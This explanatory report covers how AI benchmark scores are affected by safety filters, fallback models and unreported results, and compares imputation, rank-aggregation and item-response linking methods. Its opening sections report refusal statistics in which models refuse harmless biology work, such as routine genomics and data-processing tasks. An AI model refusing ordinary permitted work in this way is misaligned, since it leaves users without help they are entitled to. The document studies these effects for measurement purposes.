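LatchBio, which builds software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology benchmarks, for a total of 10,552 runs. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but only 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Pi led to more refusals than Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio tested. But with Opus 5, Claude Code led to more refusals than Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity, so testers can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points.

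This difference in refusal rates matters a lot when refusals count as failures. Suppose a model gets 60% of the tasks that aren't refused right. With LatchBio's two refusal rates, it would score 0.507 × 60% ≈ 30% in Pi and 0.832 × 60% ≈ 50% in Claude Code.

LatchBio also found that most refusals on biosecurity tests came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter had rejected the question itself. On the other tests, most came after the model had started work. In a typical run of this kind, the model had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the refusal. In 40% of these runs, it had opened a common type of biological data file. A harness that shows the model more raw data, or shows it earlier, might therefore trigger the filter more often, though LatchBio did not test this explanation.

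Results also depend on which service a tester uses to reach the model. UK AISI notes that the automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own API. The setting has no effect on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, or in Anthropic's cheaper batch mode. A tester on one of those cloud services gets refusals where a tester on Anthropic's API gets answers from Opus 4.8. When the fallback is on, however, the API no longer reports which category of filter stopped the request, so a tester who wants to know why the model was blocked has to run those items again with the fallback off.

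Developers can also change a filter after the test. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with additional safeguards. In *Fable 5 is back*, Mercor compares the two versions on its own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, the score for diagnosing faults from a running system's data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for connecting systems fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%. A score for a filtered model should include a date, since the name alone doesn't identify which version was tested.

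### What each policy rewards

| Policy | What it estimates | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks count as wrong | What a user without a fallback receives | Loose filters |
| Fallback answers count | What a user with the fallback receives | A strong second model |
| Only untouched tasks count | Ability on tasks the filter lets through | Filters that stop hard tasks |
| Test with filters off | Ability | Nothing about filters |

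Giving no credit for blocked tasks accurately reflects what some customers experience. Someone who sends a harmless genetics question to the API and gets nothing back does not benefit from 93% accuracy. But the rule also penalizes the developer for every task a cautious filter blocks. Anthropic could have gained up to 38 points on this version of the GPQA score by letting the questions through, without improving the model. Standard benchmarks consist mostly of harmless questions, so unnecessary blocks lower the score, while stopping a dangerous request earns no credit. If such rankings influence developers, they encourage weaker safeguards.

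Counting fallback answers removes most of that pressure, perhaps too much. Suppose a filter blocks 40% of a test's questions, and the main model would have got 90% of those right, while the fallback model gets 85%. The filter lowers the score by 0.4 × 90 = 36 points if blocked questions count as wrong, but by only 0.4 × (90 − 85) = 2 points if the fallback answers count. The developer then has little reason to make the filter more precise, and readers can't tell that 40% of the answers came from another model. The rule also favours companies with a good second model, since a company without one would lose all 36 points with the same filter.

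When a score covers only the tasks that a filter left untouched, the average can be far off, as it can whenever results are missing selectively. In LatchBio's tests, the model's refusals depended on the task. It almost always refused work on pathogens and often refused to interpret human genomes, but it never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice and readily wrote routine data-processing code. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that a numerical comparison with Opus 5 would be difficult because so few tasks were left and they varied in difficulty, so it described differences between individual answers instead.

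The minimum precaution is to compare all models on the same remaining tasks, as Agents' Last Exam did, but even this can mislead. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 led 92.9 to 92.0. The comparison left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those count as zeros for Fable 5, its average over all 943 tasks falls to 90.3. Opus 4.8 then leads if it averaged more than about 32 on the 26 tasks, a threshold far below its average of 92.0 on the others. This calculation is possible because Tessl disclosed the exclusion.

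Testing without the filters measures ability directly, but usually only the developer can do it. R&D World (2026) collected Anthropic's own scores for the two versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, so safeguards lowered the public model's score by 3.7 points even with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, both scored 85.0%. Scores like Mythos 5's help in judging how fast AI is advancing or what a stolen model could do, but they are a poor guide for buyers, who can't get that version.

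No single score serves all these readers, but a tester needs to publish only three counts per test for each model: the tasks it solved alone, the tasks solved with a fallback model's help, and the tasks on which a filter intervened. With these counts and the total number of tasks, readers can calculate every score in the SRE Bench example. Vals AI comes close to publishing these counts in its notes on individual models. However, the general rules in its *Methodology* don't mention refusals or fallbacks, so someone who reads only the leaderboard would not know that there is a question about how to score them.

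Safeguards need a separate test, because scores on harmless questions can't show whether a filter's benefits outweigh the harmless requests it blocks. The paired design that Liu and colleagues used for agents would suit this well. Each pair would have a dangerous and a harmless request on the same subject, and the developer would get credit only if the filter stopped the first and let the second through. A system with no filter would score zero, as would one that blocked every biology request.

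## Filling in benchmarks that a developer did not report

An unreported result leaves only an empty cell, whereas a tester whose question was blocked by a filter usually has a log entry and can ask the question again. Anyone who wants a composite score needs a rule for handling the empty cell. Leaderboard organisers and researchers have used or proposed at least seven such rules, and the choice of rule can move a model from first place to last.

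In an invented example, a leaderboard compares three models on four equally weighted tests. The developer of model B ran all four, got 50 on the last one and published only the first three scores.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 88 | 78 | 72 | unpublished (50) | 72 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 68.25 |

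With complete results, the order is A, B, C. Working only from the published scores, the seven rules give:

| Rule | Value in B's empty cell | B's result | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the test for B and reweight | 79.3, in effect | 79.3 | B, A, C |
| Fill with zero | 0 | 59.5 | A, C, B |
| Fill with the column average | 59 | 74.25 | A, B, C |
| Blend column average and own average equally | 69.2 | 76.8 | B, A, C |
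| Predict from the other scores | 62.5 | 75.1 | B, A, C |
| Aggregate partial rankings | The middle rank | 5 points (A 6.7, C 0.3) | A, B, C |
| Require full coverage | None | Unranked | A, C |

B's published scores add up to 238. A total of 300 would match A's average, so B ranks first if the missing score is filled in with anything above 62. A total of 273 would match C's average, so B ranks last if the value is below 35. Any value between 35 and 62 gives the correct order, even if it differs from B's true score.

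One example can't show which rule is best. If B had scored 70 on the fourth test, its true average would be 77, and using the column average would wrongly rank it second.

### Dropping the test and reweighting

The simplest rule averages the reported scores, scaling up their weights to make up for the missing one. This is the same as filling the empty cell with the model's own average. For B, that average is 79.3, which is 29.3 points above the true score of 50.

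Of that error, 16.8 points come from the fourth test being harder, since A and C average 75.8 on the first three tests and 59 on the fourth. The other 12.5 points come from B being unusually weak on the fourth test. An evaluator can use other models' scores to correct for a test's difficulty, but not to detect a weakness that shows up only in the missing score.

An organiser could instead drop the fourth test for all three models. A would then average 80, B 79.3 and C 71.7. This order is right, but A's lead over B shrinks from 3 points to less than 1, and B's developer has in effect removed a test from every model's average by not reporting a score. In a sparse table, the models may also have no tests in common. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the model pairs in the repository Every Eval Ever have no benchmark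 in common.

Filling gaps with a model's own average is easier to defend when the gaps are few and have nothing to do with the results. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) collected the results of 18 models on 61,498 prompts, but 4.29% were missing, partly because some model versions had become unavailable. It used a prediction method to fill the gaps for 12 models. The other six were held out of that method's training, so their gaps were filled with each model's own average. If 4.29% of a model's results are missing, the worst possible fill values can move its average by at most 4.3 points out of 100.

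### Zero, the column average and a blend

Zero is an implausibly low estimate of B's score on a test where the other two models got about 60. Even random guessing would score 25 on questions with four options. Counting the missing result as zero does show that B's true average can't be below 59.5. But when used for ranking, the rule can put a model with more reported results above one with better results. A model that averages 90 on half the tests gets 45 and ranks below one that averages 50 on all of them. The best argument for counting missing results as zero is that it might persuade developers to publish them.

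Filling the gap with the column average assumes that B would do as well on the missing test as the average model with a reported score. This uses nothing we know about B, so it lowers the overall scores of strong models and raises those of weak ones. If C's developer withheld C's score of 80 on the first test, C would get the average of A's and B's scores, 89, and its overall score would rise from 68.25 to 70.5.

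This average also depends on which other models are in the table. If a fourth company releases a model that scores 90 on the fourth test, the column average rises from 59 to 69.3, B's overall score rises to 76.8, and B overtakes A, although nobody has learned anything new about B. If several developers withhold poor scores on the same test, the column average will be too high an estimate for all of them.

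A blend uses both averages:

fill value = w × own average + (1 − w) × column average

With w = 0.5, B gets 69.2 for the missing test and comes first. It comes first at any w above about 0.15, so the ranking depends on the organiser's choice of w. The organiser could choose w by hiding known scores and seeing which value predicts them best. But the blend still has a basic flaw, because B's own average comes from easier tests.

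### Predicting the missing score

A better estimate adds the model's average lead over the others to the column average. On the first three tests, B averages 3.5 points more than the average of A and C, so its predicted score on the fourth is 59 + 3.5 = 62.5. This fully corrects for the harder test but still puts B first, by about 0.1 points, because the prediction can't account for B's 12.5-point weakness on that test.

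BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, is a more elaborate version of this calculation:

1. It converts each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), called the logit. This stretches the two ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%.
2. It rescales each benchmark's column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
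3. It fits the formula below to the known scores and uses it to predict the missing ones.
4. It converts the predictions back to percentages.

The formula is

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The first three terms do what the simple calculation did for B. Each of the last two multiplies a number for the model (u₁ or u₂) by a number for the benchmark (v₁ or v₂). These products allow for patterns such as a group of models that does better on coding than its general level suggests. The method is called rank-2 matrix completion because it uses two such products. It fits the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then fits the benchmarks' numbers while holding the models' fixed, and repeats.

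Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it predicted hidden scores best. In blocks of the table with no gaps, two factors also explained over 90% of the variation between models. The first factor tracks general capability, and the second runs from long-context and coding tests at one end to competition maths and agentic search at the other. But the blocks are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models, which can differ in at most five independent ways once each benchmark's average is subtracted, so two factors were bound to explain much of the variation.

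#### How accurate the predictions are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. When they filled in a benchmark's hidden scores with these predictions, 83.8% of the affected model pairs were in the right order, as were 92.1% of those whose true scores differed by at least 5 points. This is useful for a rough comparison, but the top models on a leaderboard are often less than 5 points apart.

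They then looked for a small set of tests that would predict the rest. With GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 known, the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five gave 4.55. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the tests were chosen on the same table used to measure it. The known scores also count as predictions with zero error, and with 84 models and five tests, they could make up as many as 420 of the 2,604 scores.

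Counting known scores as errors of zero has a larger effect in the trial on 27 newly released models, where BenchPress learned only from models released earlier. The typical median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. All 27 models had more than 20 published scores. For a model with 21 scores, ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the eleven errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

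BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each of its predictions is. The fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points. Predictions were better for models with many known scores and close peers, and for benchmarks with results from many models. They were worse for weaker models. Scores for a little-tested model from a new developer are therefore hard to predict, and many of them are probably missing.

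#### Why withheld scores may be different

All of these tests hid published scores. The error on scores that developers chose not to publish is unknown, and there is good reason to expect it to be larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't mention selective reporting in their list of limitations. They aimed to help people decide which benchmarks are worth running, and hiding scores at random is a reasonable check for that purpose.

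The direction of prediction errors matters as much as their size. If a developer withholds disappointing results, meaning scores lower than the model's other results would suggest, predictions based on those other results will tend to be too high. Suppose a composite includes ten predicted scores, each off by 5 points. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they mostly cancel, and the average of the ten is typically off by about 1.6 points. If all ten predictions are too high, the average is off by the full 5 points.

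A better check would use scores that independent testers measured on benchmarks the developer left out. One could predict those scores from the ones the developer published and see whether the predictions are too high on average. The BenchPress data would allow a version of this, since every score in it is stored with its source. The comparison would have to account for differences in test settings between developers and independent testers.

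Newer methods may not solve the problem. Saha and colleagues trained MatrixFormer on artificial tables in which the chance that a value was missing sometimes depended on the value itself, as it does when developers withhold poor scores. On benchmark scores, MatrixFormer did better than kernel ridge regression, a standard prediction method, with the BenchPress data but worse with data from MMLU and from MTEB, a benchmark for text-embedding models.

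Language models can also predict scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the results of five similar models and asked it for the missing score. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks included. Without the names, the error was 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The advantage from names may come partly from leaderboards in GPT-5.5's training data, so it might not apply to unpublished results.

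Helm and colleagues also use the text of models' replies. Their method measures how similarly two models respond to similar questions, even if they never answered the same ones, and predicts a missing score from the scores of models that respond alike. On 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, combining this method with matrix completion cut the average error from 9.6 to 6.9 points. On 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, the error fell only from 10.5 to 10.0. The method is useful for unreported results because outsiders can collect replies from any model they can access. Here too, however, the researchers themselves removed the results, without regard to whether they were good or bad.

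### Aggregating partial rankings

Himmi and colleagues avoid estimating scores. They turn each test into a ranking of the systems that took it and combine the rankings. For the three invented models, the method works like this:

1. Rank the systems that have a score on each test. On the fourth test, A is ahead of C, and B has no place.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps this order. There are three: B-A-C, A-B-C and A-C-B.
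3. For each pair, work out the share of these rankings in which one system is ahead of the other. A is ahead of C in all three, B is ahead of A in one, and B is ahead of C in two. Two systems that both lack a score are each ahead half the time.
4. Add up each system's shares against all its rivals, over all the tests. This is its Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting method, and the highest count wins.

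For a complete ranking of three systems, the Borda count gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. The totals are:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With B's true score included, the totals would be 7, 4 and 1. B gains a point by leaving the test out but stays second.

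Listing all the compatible rankings quickly becomes impossible as the number of systems grows, so Himmi and colleagues derive the shares directly. If k systems took a test, a missing system is ahead of the one in place r in r/(k + 1) of the compatible rankings, because it is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 gaps in the order.

Ranks avoid the problem that differences in test difficulty cause for simple averages. B gets no advantage from skipping a hard test, because the test is equally hard for its rivals. Ranks also don't depend on a test's units, so a benchmark scored from 0 to 2,000 doesn't outweigh one scored from 0 to 100. But ranks ignore margins, so B's 2-point lead over A on the third test counts as much as a 20-point lead would.

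#### What the method does with a missing system

Averaging over all compatible rankings always places a missing system in the middle, at rank (n + 1)/2 out of n. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which each voter ranks only one option. All the scores then cluster around that middle value, and the ranking can't be recovered. On a leaderboard, a strong system therefore loses by missing a test and a weak one gains, as with the column average.

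An example from Himmi and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback. They took ten systems and four groups of tasks from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, and removed 18 of the 40 scores. M7 kept only one score, 92.6 on sentence retrieval, where it ranked third of six systems. Simple averaging ranked M7 first overall, because all the systems score high on sentence retrieval. The new method ranked M7 fifth and gave first place to M0, which had led in all three task groups where it still had a score.

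But M5 came sixth, ahead of M4, M8 and M9, even though it had no scores left to judge it by and they each had at least one. Himmi and colleagues warn that their method may not rank a system consistently if all its results are missing, so a leaderboard that uses it should set a minimum coverage.

#### How it compares with averaging

In a preprint, Himmi and colleagues randomly removed growing shares of the scores from several language benchmarks. They then measured how closely each method's ranking agreed with the one it had produced from the full table, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their method beat simple averaging by more than 0.1, and its advantage was largest when about 5% to 40% of the scores were missing.

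The two methods agreed on the best system in only 10% of these trials on GLUE, which had 105 systems, and 52% on GEM, which had 22.

This shows that the method is stable when scores go missing at random. It doesn't show that the rankings are correct, because each method was compared only with its own earlier output. A rule that ignored the scores and sorted systems by name would get a perfect result. The trials also provide little evidence about withheld scores. Himmi and colleagues mention that a system that is poor only on its missing task could get a misleading rank, which is B's situation.

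Their remedy is a margin of error for each pair of systems:

margin = √(−ln δ / 2z)

Here z is the number of direct comparisons and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 1%, even a model that wins every shared test needs at least ten shared tests before the margin excludes a tie. B and A share only three, so the margin can't exclude a tie between them. The margin accounts for chance in the available comparisons, but not for tests that a developer left out on purpose.

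#### Later work on partial rankings

Later studies in neighbouring fields also favour combining comparisons over averaging scores. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) tested ways of ranking recommendation algorithms when some comparisons are missing. Rankings based on averages or sums quickly became inconsistent, with more cases where X beats Y and Y beats Z but X doesn't beat Z. Rankings from two statistical models, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, stayed much more consistent. These models estimate each system's strength from the comparisons that took place, so they need no fill values.

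*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) applies Plackett-Luce to results on individual test samples, including data from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. It checks the resulting rankings against average scores on the original benchmarks, so it treats the ranking by average score on complete data as correct.

*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) compared the Borda count with other methods for machine-learning systems that rank labels. The bucket pivot method had the best average place when no positions were missing, but the Borda count was best when 30% or 60% were missing. These findings don't show how well the methods work when developers choose which results to leave out.

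### Requiring full coverage

The strictest rule ranks only models with a score on every test. It makes no guesses about B, but it also has nothing to tell a reader who wants to know whether to use B. On tables compiled from published scores, it excludes almost everyone. In the BenchPress data, the largest groups of models with complete results were:

| Benchmarks required | Models with a score on all of them |
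|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

The rule works much better if the organiser, or anyone who submits a model, can run the missing tests. HAKARI-Bench, a leaderboard for text-retrieval models, ranks only models that have completed every task in the scope a reader selects, and sorts them by Borda score by default. A reader who narrows the scope to one language can see models that were missing from the full ranking, and each table still compares all its models on the same tasks.

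HELM has also run the tests itself, so Helm and colleagues could find 93 models with results on all 18 tasks they used. Its original leaderboard sorted models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. If we skip B's missing test, the win rates in the example are 0.875 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C. The order is right, but B's win rate is too high, since it would be 0.5 with B's true score included.

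Another drawback of mean win rate, analysed in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), is that adding or removing a third model can change which of two others ranks higher. The alternative is to compare the two by which does better on most of the tests they share. If A beats B on two of three shared tests, no new model can change that. However, this method doesn't always produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

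MTEB also uses Borda ranks. CodeSOTA's *Embeddings* reproduces an MTEB table from a model's documentation and notes that its rows are ordered by Borda rank, not average score. As the benchmark has grown, it has become harder to get a model's results on every task. The expanded version described in *MMTEB* (2025) has over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages.

Even a strict coverage rule depends on accurate records of which tasks each model has completed. In *Which retrieval task is missing?*, Mihaiii tried to find out why a model called Bulbasaur didn't appear properly on the MTEB leaderboard. It seemed to lack a score for CQADupstackRetrieval, a task that wasn't in the script submitters were told to run. That name stood for 12 smaller tasks, and Mihaiii had already run them all. Organisers should check for apparent gaps like this before they exclude a model or fill in a score.

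### Shared tests and uncertainty ranges

The leaderboard site BenchLM reports that it revised its treatment of missing results in July 2026. Its ranking had placed Qwen3.7 Max below Qwen3.7 Plus, although Max had won 27 of the 32 tests that both had taken. The new rule changed 170 of the site's 272 scores. Ten days later, BenchLM replaced fixed fill values with wider uncertainty for models with missing results.

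That order looks wrong. D won 83% of the shared tests, and the formula from Himmi and colleagues gives a margin of 28 points at δ = 1%, so the lead is too large to attribute to chance if the tests are roughly independent. E could still belong above D if it won its five tests by a lot or did much better on tests that D hadn't taken. A leaderboard can find such cases automatically by listing every pair in which the lower-ranked model won most of the shared tests.

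An organiser can also show a wider range of uncertainty for models with missing results. This is more honest than using a fixed fill value, but it still requires an estimate, because a sorted table needs one number per model and the range needs a centre. Centring B's range on the predicted average of 75.1 would put B level with A, while centring it on the column-average result of 74.25 would put B slightly behind.

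The width of a prediction's uncertainty range is just as hard to set. BenchPress can give each prediction a 90% range based on its errors in predicting published scores that were hidden from it. About 90% of the true scores will fall inside these ranges if the missing scores resemble the published ones. If developers mostly withhold results that are worse than expected, fewer will fall inside, and most of the others will fall below.

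## Linking models that took different tests

Organisers can also rank models by using the available scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so that a model gets credit for doing well on a hard test. They don't need to average scores or fill empty cells. Psychometricians developed this method for exams in which students sit different papers. They call it linking because it uses shared tests or test-takers to put all of the test-takers on one scale.

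The usual tool is the two-parameter model from item response theory (IRT). It gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50%.
- a is the item's discrimination, or slope, which sets how fast the chance rises as ability passes b.

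If a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. An ability of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and an ability of 2 raises it to 88%. With a = 2, an ability of 1 is enough for 88%. The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that the two-parameter model still assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item.

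The same curve works for whole benchmarks if the expected score takes the place of the probability. Solving it for θ shows what ability each score implies:

θ = b + logit(score)/a

where the logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), as in BenchPress.

### How shared models connect two tests

Suppose three models have taken a maths test and a coding test, but some results are missing. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the maths test has a difficulty of 0.

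| | Maths | Coding | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| Model B | 82% | – | 1.5 |
| Model C | – | 73% | 2 |

A's 73% in maths has a logit of 1, so A's ability is 1. A scored 50% in coding, so the coding test's difficulty equals A's ability of 1. C scored 73% on the coding test, which puts C's ability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 2. C therefore ranks above B, even though B has the higher score and the two took no test in common.

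Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and unit, because the scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The example set the scale by giving the maths test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The choice doesn't affect the models' ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) sets the scale using models instead of a test, with GPT-4o at zero and the standard deviation across models as the unit.

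The example is weak because it compares B and C only through A. If the coding test's difficulty is actually 0.5, and A got only 50% because it is unusually weak at coding, then C's ability is 1.5, the same as B's. If many models had taken both tests, such quirks would mostly cancel, though perhaps not if the models all came from one developer and shared the same weaknesses. If no model had taken both, the table would give us no way to compare B and C.

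In real data, some ability estimates become unreliable when models have few tests in common. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relaxed its minimum number of tests per model, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out implausibly strong or weak. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the abilities of 782 models to measure how fast AI prices have fallen at constant quality. The standard errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. Zhu puts the standard deviation of true ability at about 0.9, so the estimate for the worst-measured model is almost uninformative.

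### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of linking on AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the original method. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 19% of the cells held a score. The procedure was:

1. Drop every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.
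2. Set all abilities and difficulties to 0 and all slopes to 1 as a starting point.
3. Adjust them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.
4. Fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Step 3 adds up errors only over scores that exist, so a missing result counts neither for nor against a model. This amounts to assuming that results are missing at random (MAR).

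The method estimates 253 numbers from those 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number. It still predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Some of the choices affect what the ability number means. Because the method uses benchmark averages rather than individual answers, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as much as the roughly 16,000 in MMLU. The paper acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different set-ups, the researchers kept the highest, which favours models tested in more set-ups, even if nobody intended it.

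#### The current version

In 2026 Epoch AI kept the same curve but switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's ability. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as the reason. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's scale, because scores near 0 or 100% provide little information about how far a model's ability is from a test's difficulty. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses its extreme scores too.

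Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models therefore have no error margin, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. The following two benchmarks have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
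| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 sharply, while WeirdML is more useful over a wide range.

Before fitting, Epoch AI changes scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, because its formula doesn't work at exactly 0% or 100%. The choice of cut-off can greatly affect how strong a perfect score looks, since the logit of 99.9% is 6.9 and the logit of 99% is 4.6. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the cut-off does affect the index.

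The new method starts by assuming only that a model's ability lies somewhere in a very wide range. It doesn't use the model's developer or release date to guess, so a model with few scores gets a wide margin of error. If a developer has withheld bad scores, the estimate at the centre of that margin will still be too high.

### Fitting the anchors first

The ECI fits all its benchmarks together, so a new benchmark can change the estimates for old models. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data haven't changed. Zhu's price study limits these shifts by first fitting ten anchor benchmarks by themselves, then holding their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else.

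These anchors set the zero point and also link the scores of older and newer models, so Zhu chose them by a rule set in advance. A benchmark qualified if it had at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from later models, and if the later models' scores had a standard deviation of at least 10 points. The spread requirement excludes tests that nearly every recent model passes. Because the anchors are fixed, a new benchmark with only a few scores can't change the link between the two periods.

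With this approach, any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale, and selective reporting can do the most harm on the anchors. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten anchors, compared with 19% on the other 54 benchmarks. Zhu also checked whether models of similar ability but different release years did equally well on each anchor. They did not on six of the nine anchors that could be checked, which is consistent with test questions leaking into training data.

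Removing those six and refitting barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the distances between models much more. Based on the point estimates of ability, the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices went from about 59% to 32%. A linked scale can therefore be good enough to rank models but a poor basis for saying that one lead is twice as large as another.

Even the ranking result is less reassuring at the top of a table than it seems, because a rank correlation of 0.998 among 500 models is compatible with a typical move of about nine places.

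Zhu also tried pulling uncertain estimates towards the average of models that went on sale in the same month. With the study's main settings, a model with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from that average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps only 22%. This adjustment makes sense for estimating prices across a market, but in a leaderboard it would lower the score of a strong model that few people have tested, much as filling gaps with the column average would.

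### What linking repairs

Take a model with 73% on a test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, which implies an ability of 1. What happens when its developer withholds a second result depends on why that result is low. In each row below, the second test also has a slope of 1, and both tests have equal weight:

| Second test | Score | Ability it implies | Estimate with both reported | Estimate with it withheld |
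|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for everyone (b = 2) | 27% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average difficulty (b = 0), model unusually weak | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Withholding the hard test doesn't change the model's estimated ability, because 27% is the score expected on it from a model with an ability of 1. A simple average would have risen from 50% to 73%. Linking fully corrects for the missing result, provided that difficulty is estimated correctly from other models' results.

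The second row has the same problem as predicting model B's missing score in the earlier example, because only the withheld result shows the weakness. Leaving that result out raises the estimated ability from 0.5 to 1.

The exact size of the effect depends on how the scores enter the fit. The estimate of 0.5 comes from minimising squared errors in logits, with equal noise on every test. For any number of tests, this gives

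estimated ability = sum of (a² × implied ability) / sum of a²

The formula for the bias is then the same as for a simple average, except that implied ability replaces the score and the missing share of the weight replaces the missing share of the tests. Because the weights are squared slopes, steep tests count for far more. With equal noise, ARC-AGI would have about seven times the weight of WeirdML, so a developer would gain much more by withholding a disappointing ARC-AGI result than a WeirdML one. The original ECI minimised squared errors in the scores themselves. That method would give 0.47 instead of 0.5 in the example, but withholding the score would cause nearly the same bias.

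A few points on the ECI can change a model's rank. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model's four published benchmark scores imply an average ECI of 166, a withheld fifth score implies 156, and all five have equal weight. The model's ECI with all five would be 164, so withholding one raises it by 2 points, as much as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. Leading models usually have many more than four scores, which reduces the effect of omitting any one.

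Selective gaps can also hurt models whose developers report every result. Suppose three models each have an ability of 1 and take a test with a difficulty of 1. They should score 50% on average, but one scores 62%, one 50% and one 38%. If the developer of the lowest-scoring model withholds its result, the test looks easier than it is, with an estimated difficulty of 0.75. The model that scored 50% then gets an estimated ability of 0.75 instead of 1 because a competitor's result is missing.

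The robustness checks on the ECI don't settle how large these effects are. In one, the Rosetta Stone paper dropped benchmarks at random, which creates the kind of gap that linking handles best. It did this 100 times and found nearly the same rate of AI progress each time, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 from the full table.

Epoch AI accepts that developers may report only their best scores and that relying on those alone could bias the index. It therefore adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether they are good or bad. In Zhu's table, which takes its scores from Epoch AI's public collection, Epoch AI ran 23% of the tests itself, independent leaderboards supplied 34%, developers supplied 26%, and 17% had no clear source. Most of the scores are therefore outside developers' control. These outside results protect against bias much better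 than anything in the formula, but only on the benchmarks that outsiders run.

### How exams treat unanswered questions

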